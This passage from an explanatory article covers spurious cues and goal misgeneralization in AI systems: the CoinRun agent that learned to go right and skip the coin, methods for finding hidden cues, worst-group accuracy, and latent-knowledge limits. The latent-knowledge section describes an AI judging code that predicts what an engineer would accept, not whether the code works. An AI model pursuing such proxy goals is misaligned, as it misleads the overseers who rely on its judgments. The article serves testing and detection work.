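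| CoinRun agent | The coin | Training | None; going right was probably easier | Yes | It ran past moved coins |
| Claude Opus 4, counting fruit with little reasoning | Irrelevant statements | Training | No bearing on the question | It never did | Nearly all right, against 80–90% with long reasoning |
| CausalRM reward model | A planted phrase | Researchers' training method | Unstable cue | No | Lost 1.7 points, against 11.4 for a standard model |
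| Inoculated Qwen2.5-7B | Spanish, while learning to write in capitals | Researchers, with an instruction | Unwanted trait | No | English capitals in 35% of answers, against 1–2% |

Ignoring the cue helped in all four examples where the cue did not predict the right answer after deployment. In the other five, it helped only twice, once because data were scarce and once because the cue's relation to the answer had changed. Neither reason applied to the parity networks or the CoinRun agent, which had plenty of training data.

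It matters less who chose what to ignore. Researchers lost accuracy when they deliberately dropped non-causal features, while Claude Opus 4 counted fruit correctly even though nobody told it which statements to leave out.

### Take-the-best in CoinRun

Nobody has used take-the-best to play CoinRun, but applying the rule to the game shows why an agent could not learn the right goal from the training levels. Suppose an agent uses the rule to choose which of two places in a level to head for, based on two cues: whether a place contains the coin, and whether it is further to the right. In training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so both cues favour the rewarded place every time. Over 1,000 levels with one comparison each, both cues have a validity of 1,000/(1,000 + 0) = 1.

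When two cues are equally valid, their validities don't determine which one the agent should check first. Either order succeeds in every training level, but when the coin is moved, an agent that checks "right" first runs past it, while one that checks "coin" first still succeeds.

The data cannot rank the cues, so which one a neural network relies on depends mostly on how easy each is to learn. Langosco and colleagues also expect networks to favour proxy goals that would reward the agent more often.

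If we move the coin in 20 of the 1,000 levels, and in those levels compare the coin's place with the right-hand end, the validity of "right" falls to 0.98 while that of "coin" stays at 1. Take-the-best then ranks the coin first, as it would if we had moved only one coin. Networks respond much less sharply, because an agent that always goes right still earns about 98% of the reward. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the cheese was somewhere within a region around the top right corner, and the agent relied on location until that region was quite large.

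A few conflicting cases may therefore be too few to change what a network learns, but enough to reveal it in a test.

### Why a test of skill cannot settle the goal

Jumping over pits is equally useful to an agent whether its goal is to go right or to get the coin. If the coin is at the end of the level, a skilled agent gets full marks with either goal, and testing it on a million more such levels would not show which one it has. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of best behaviours in every training situation. In such an environment, a higher score is evidence of more skill but not of which goal the agent has.

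An agent's behavior when the goals conflict is better evidence, provided the tester also checks the agent's skill. For example, an agent that falls into a pit before reaching a moved coin hasn't shown which goal it prefers.

Inspecting a network is not yet a reliable alternative to observing its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes an experiment with up to 1,000 simple networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A second program received their raw weights but could not learn to identify each network's task. The paper concludes that goals are not directly encoded in weights. One kind of probe is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and running the networks on data from both tasks would probably have shown which task each was trained on.

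### Six tests in order

A tester who wants to know what a system relies on can work through these steps:

1. Name the rival cues that could explain the system's success.
2. Find or build cases where the cues call for different answers.
3. Score those cases separately.
4. Mask or swap each cue.
5. Repeat the tests across several training runs.
6. Check the result on a few labelled cases from deployment.

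The order matters because the cues have to be identified before anyone can build a case where they conflict. The cases in step 2 can also be flawed. In the maze with the yellow line, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the agent often couldn't see the line, so an agent that went to the gem may not have had a choice. The answers treated as correct need checking too. Where a simulator is available, an adversary that looks for high regret can do some of the searching.

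### Finding cues that nobody has named

Most remedies also require knowing the cue in advance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods, and all but one of them need labels showing which examples contain the cue. Several recent methods try to find the cue first.

For text, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search in three main steps:

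1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false.
2. A program keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. A language model edits examples so that the pattern disappears but the right answer stays the same. If the classifier becomes less confident in the label that went with the pattern, it was using the pattern.

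They tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the second step. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Neither used a pattern with "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, although the odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when that pattern was present. A strong correlation in the data is therefore a reason to test a cue, but it doesn't show that the system relies on that cue.

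UNMASK can only find patterns that fit in a line of code, so it misses cues such as topic and style. The edits it accepts don't always keep the right answer either; 94 of the 100 checked did.

*SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unexpected associations in models that match images with words. For the concept "person" in one image collection, its top candidates included "smiling", "young girl" and "white shirt". *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) takes candidates from several networks' representations of the same images and tests each one in the network of interest, since a pattern found in only one representation may be noise. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for spurious concepts in a trained vision model without changing its weights.

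A system's errors can also help show whether it relies on a spurious cue. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, give more weight to examples where a model assigns the right answer a low probability. They find the directions in the model's internal representation along which these examples vary most, and correct its answers only along those directions. On intensive-care records, this raised the lowest accuracy in any patient group from 72.1% to 78.2%, without group labels. But the method needs errors to learn from, and the CoinRun agent made none about the coin's position in training.

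It is hard to know how well any of these methods finds an unknown cue, because researchers can score them only against cues they already know. Ravuru and Srivastava, for example, chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which spurious features each model used.

### Scoring the conflicting cases separately

Suppose a test has 1,000 cases with two possible answers each. In 50 of them, a spurious cue points to the wrong answer. Two invented systems score as follows:

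| System | 950 ordinary cases | 50 conflicting cases | All 1,000 cases | If half of all cases conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 941 right (99%) | 29 right (58%) | 97% | 79% |
| B | 902 right (95%) | 48 right (96%) | 95% | 95% |

A has the higher overall score but does far worse when the cue misleads. Fifty conflicting cases are enough to show this difference, since the 95% confidence intervals run from about 44% to 71% for A and from 87% to 99% for B.

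The last column is based on the assumption that each system's accuracy on each kind of case stays the same and only the mix of cases changes. *ProME* (2026) describes this as a subpopulation shift. Under this assumption, A remains the better choice as long as fewer than about 10% of cases conflict. Someone who knows that conflicts will stay rare, and that errors on them do no more harm than other errors, could reasonably prefer A.

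A system that followed only the spurious cue would get every conflicting case wrong, so Chou and Hoang treat scores near zero, rather than near chance, as the sign of a shortcut. Since A scored 58% on these cases, it must also be using some other information, or guessing in some of them.

### Worst-group accuracy and its limits

The 50 conflicting cases may also be of different kinds. Say that 25 show cows on a beach and 25 show camels on grass, and that A gets 24 of the cows right but only 5 of the camels. Its score is still 29 out of 50, but its accuracy on camels is 20%. Researchers therefore often divide test cases into groups by both answer and cue, and report worst-group accuracy:

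worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy in any group

Training can also target this number, as Group DRO does for known groups, but Group DRO gives no direct control over a group that nobody has labelled. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always at least one group whose omission leads to one of two outcomes. Either the ordinary model is already among the best solutions for the remaining groups, or one of those best solutions does worse on the omitted group than the ordinary model. They don't prove this for every group. Relevant groups can also appear after training, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic when new variants and vaccines changed which patients doctors needed to distinguish.

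With many small groups, the lowest score is partly bad luck. If a system is truly 90% accurate in every group and each group has 50 test cases, its worst group will score on average about 85.5% with four groups and about 79% with 64. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) suggests using several of the worst groups instead of only one.

The worst group can also change from one evaluation to the next. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) measured coverage, which is how often a set of candidate answers includes the right one. It found that, with a separate threshold for each group, the group that most often came last did so in only 30–41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if all four groups were equally likely to come last. Fixing one group therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest are safe.

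Even a correct list of groups doesn't protect against changes within a group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), a method called PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but its performance dropped by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed. The projection for A and B would fail in the same way if the cows on the beach were a different breed from those in the test.

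Improving accuracy on one group can reduce it on another. Ravuru and Srivastava also used UNMASK on classifiers of toxic online comments, which tend to treat any mention of certain identities as a sign of toxicity. Retraining BERT's last layer on groups built from UNMASK's patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. With another correction method, UNMASK's patterns led to better accuracy than a list of telltale words on harmless comments about all eight identities, but worse accuracy on toxic ones. Ravuru and Srivastava think the classifier had become less likely to treat identity words in general as a sign of toxicity, which also made it miss abuse aimed at those groups.

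### Masking and swapping

Conflicting cases show that a system goes wrong. To help find out why, testers can hide one input, as with the cloned driver, or replace it, as when researchers swapped in another patient's X-ray. They can also compare pairs of cases that differ in only one attribute.

Masking one cue at a time can miss a cue that has a substitute. Suppose a network recognises cows by either grass or a fence. Hiding only one of them changes nothing because the network can still use the other, so the tester would wrongly conclude that it ignores the background. Hiding both at once would reveal that the network relies on them.

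A different weakness of swaps is that the tester has to know how the swap affects the right answer. In the Rubber Ruler Test, Tanaka and colleagues stretched and squeezed values. The algorithms only compared solutions, so this could not change which algorithm won, and a drop in accuracy revealed a shortcut. If algorithms use the size of the values, stretching can change which one wins, and a drop may mean only that the model failed to predict a real change.

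The same experiments show that an ordinary score can badly mislead someone choosing between designs. On the original test problems, models that received only ranks came last for every set of algorithms, including the sets for which they held up best under stretching.

### Repeating the training

One trained network shows what the training method can produce, but not how often. One capable maze agent out of 512 preferred a white gem. If that is the true rate, someone who trained 100 agents would have about an 82% chance of seeing none with this preference. Even if none of the 100 runs fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

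Repeated runs are also expensive, so developers of large models can rarely do many. They are most useful for evaluating a training method. To decide whether to release a particular model, developers need to test the final version of that model, since some of Chou and Hoang's networks learned the true rule and later lost it.

### A few labels from deployment

The earlier tests use conflicts that someone imagined or built. Cases from deployment show which conflicts occur in practice, but a small random sample can miss them. If 10% of cases contain a conflict, a random sample of 16 has a nearly one in five chance of including none.

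Choosing the cases well makes a few labels go much further. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, start with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients in the images already have a drain in their chest, so a network can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads:

1. Every head learns to give the right answers on the labelled training data.
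2. At the same time, training makes the heads' predictions on unlabelled deployment cases as independent of one another as possible.
3. A person labels the deployment cases on which the heads disagree most.
4. The head with the most right answers on those cases becomes the final system.

Independence between heads works better than simple disagreement, because two heads that always gave opposite answers on the deployment cases could still be using the same cue.

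When the spurious cue matched the label in every training example, DivDis with four labels from deployment did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. DivDis needs unlabelled cases in which the cues conflict, and one of its heads must have learned something close to the right rule. Four labels are also too few to separate two rules that are nearly equally accurate, because the number needed grows as the gap in accuracy shrinks.

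### When no available case separates the rivals

Sometimes the tester can't get any conflicting cases before deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say their method needs such cases. Without them, developers may have to rely on other approaches, such as using an agent that asks for help.

In other cases the conflicts exist but nobody can label them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an AI trained to judge whether code is correct, using a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code works. The two differ only for code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the engineer would label incorrectly. The paper also proves that if the training labels contain mistakes the AI can learn to predict, an AI that performs as well as possible on those labels under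 every shift in conditions will always predict what the engineer would say.

Other people can sometimes supply the missing cases. A programmer could plant a subtle flaw that the engineer would overlook, and would know the right answer. But an AI that detects planted flaws may still follow the engineer's judgment on kinds of flaws that nobody knows how to plant.

Observers can sometimes still rule out certain behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out when this is possible for an AI whose goal is known and whose beliefs about the effects of its actions are accurate in the situations observed so far. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. About 40% of patients have good blood pressure, and for them one treatment always works and the other works half the time. Doctors then also give every patient a drug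 that produces good blood pressure.

The observations don't show what the AI believes about how the other 60% will respond in this new condition. It could expect the better treatment to work for 40% to 100% of all patients, and the other for 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so observers can't rule out either choice. If 90% of patients had started with good blood pressure, the ranges would be 90–100% and 45–55%, and observers could rule out the worse treatment.

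This calculation assumes the AI's goal is known. If the goal is uncertain too, as it was in CoinRun, developers can rule out even less from past behaviour. They can then limit the system to conditions where the possible goals lead to the same action, or remove a cue they know is irrelevant.
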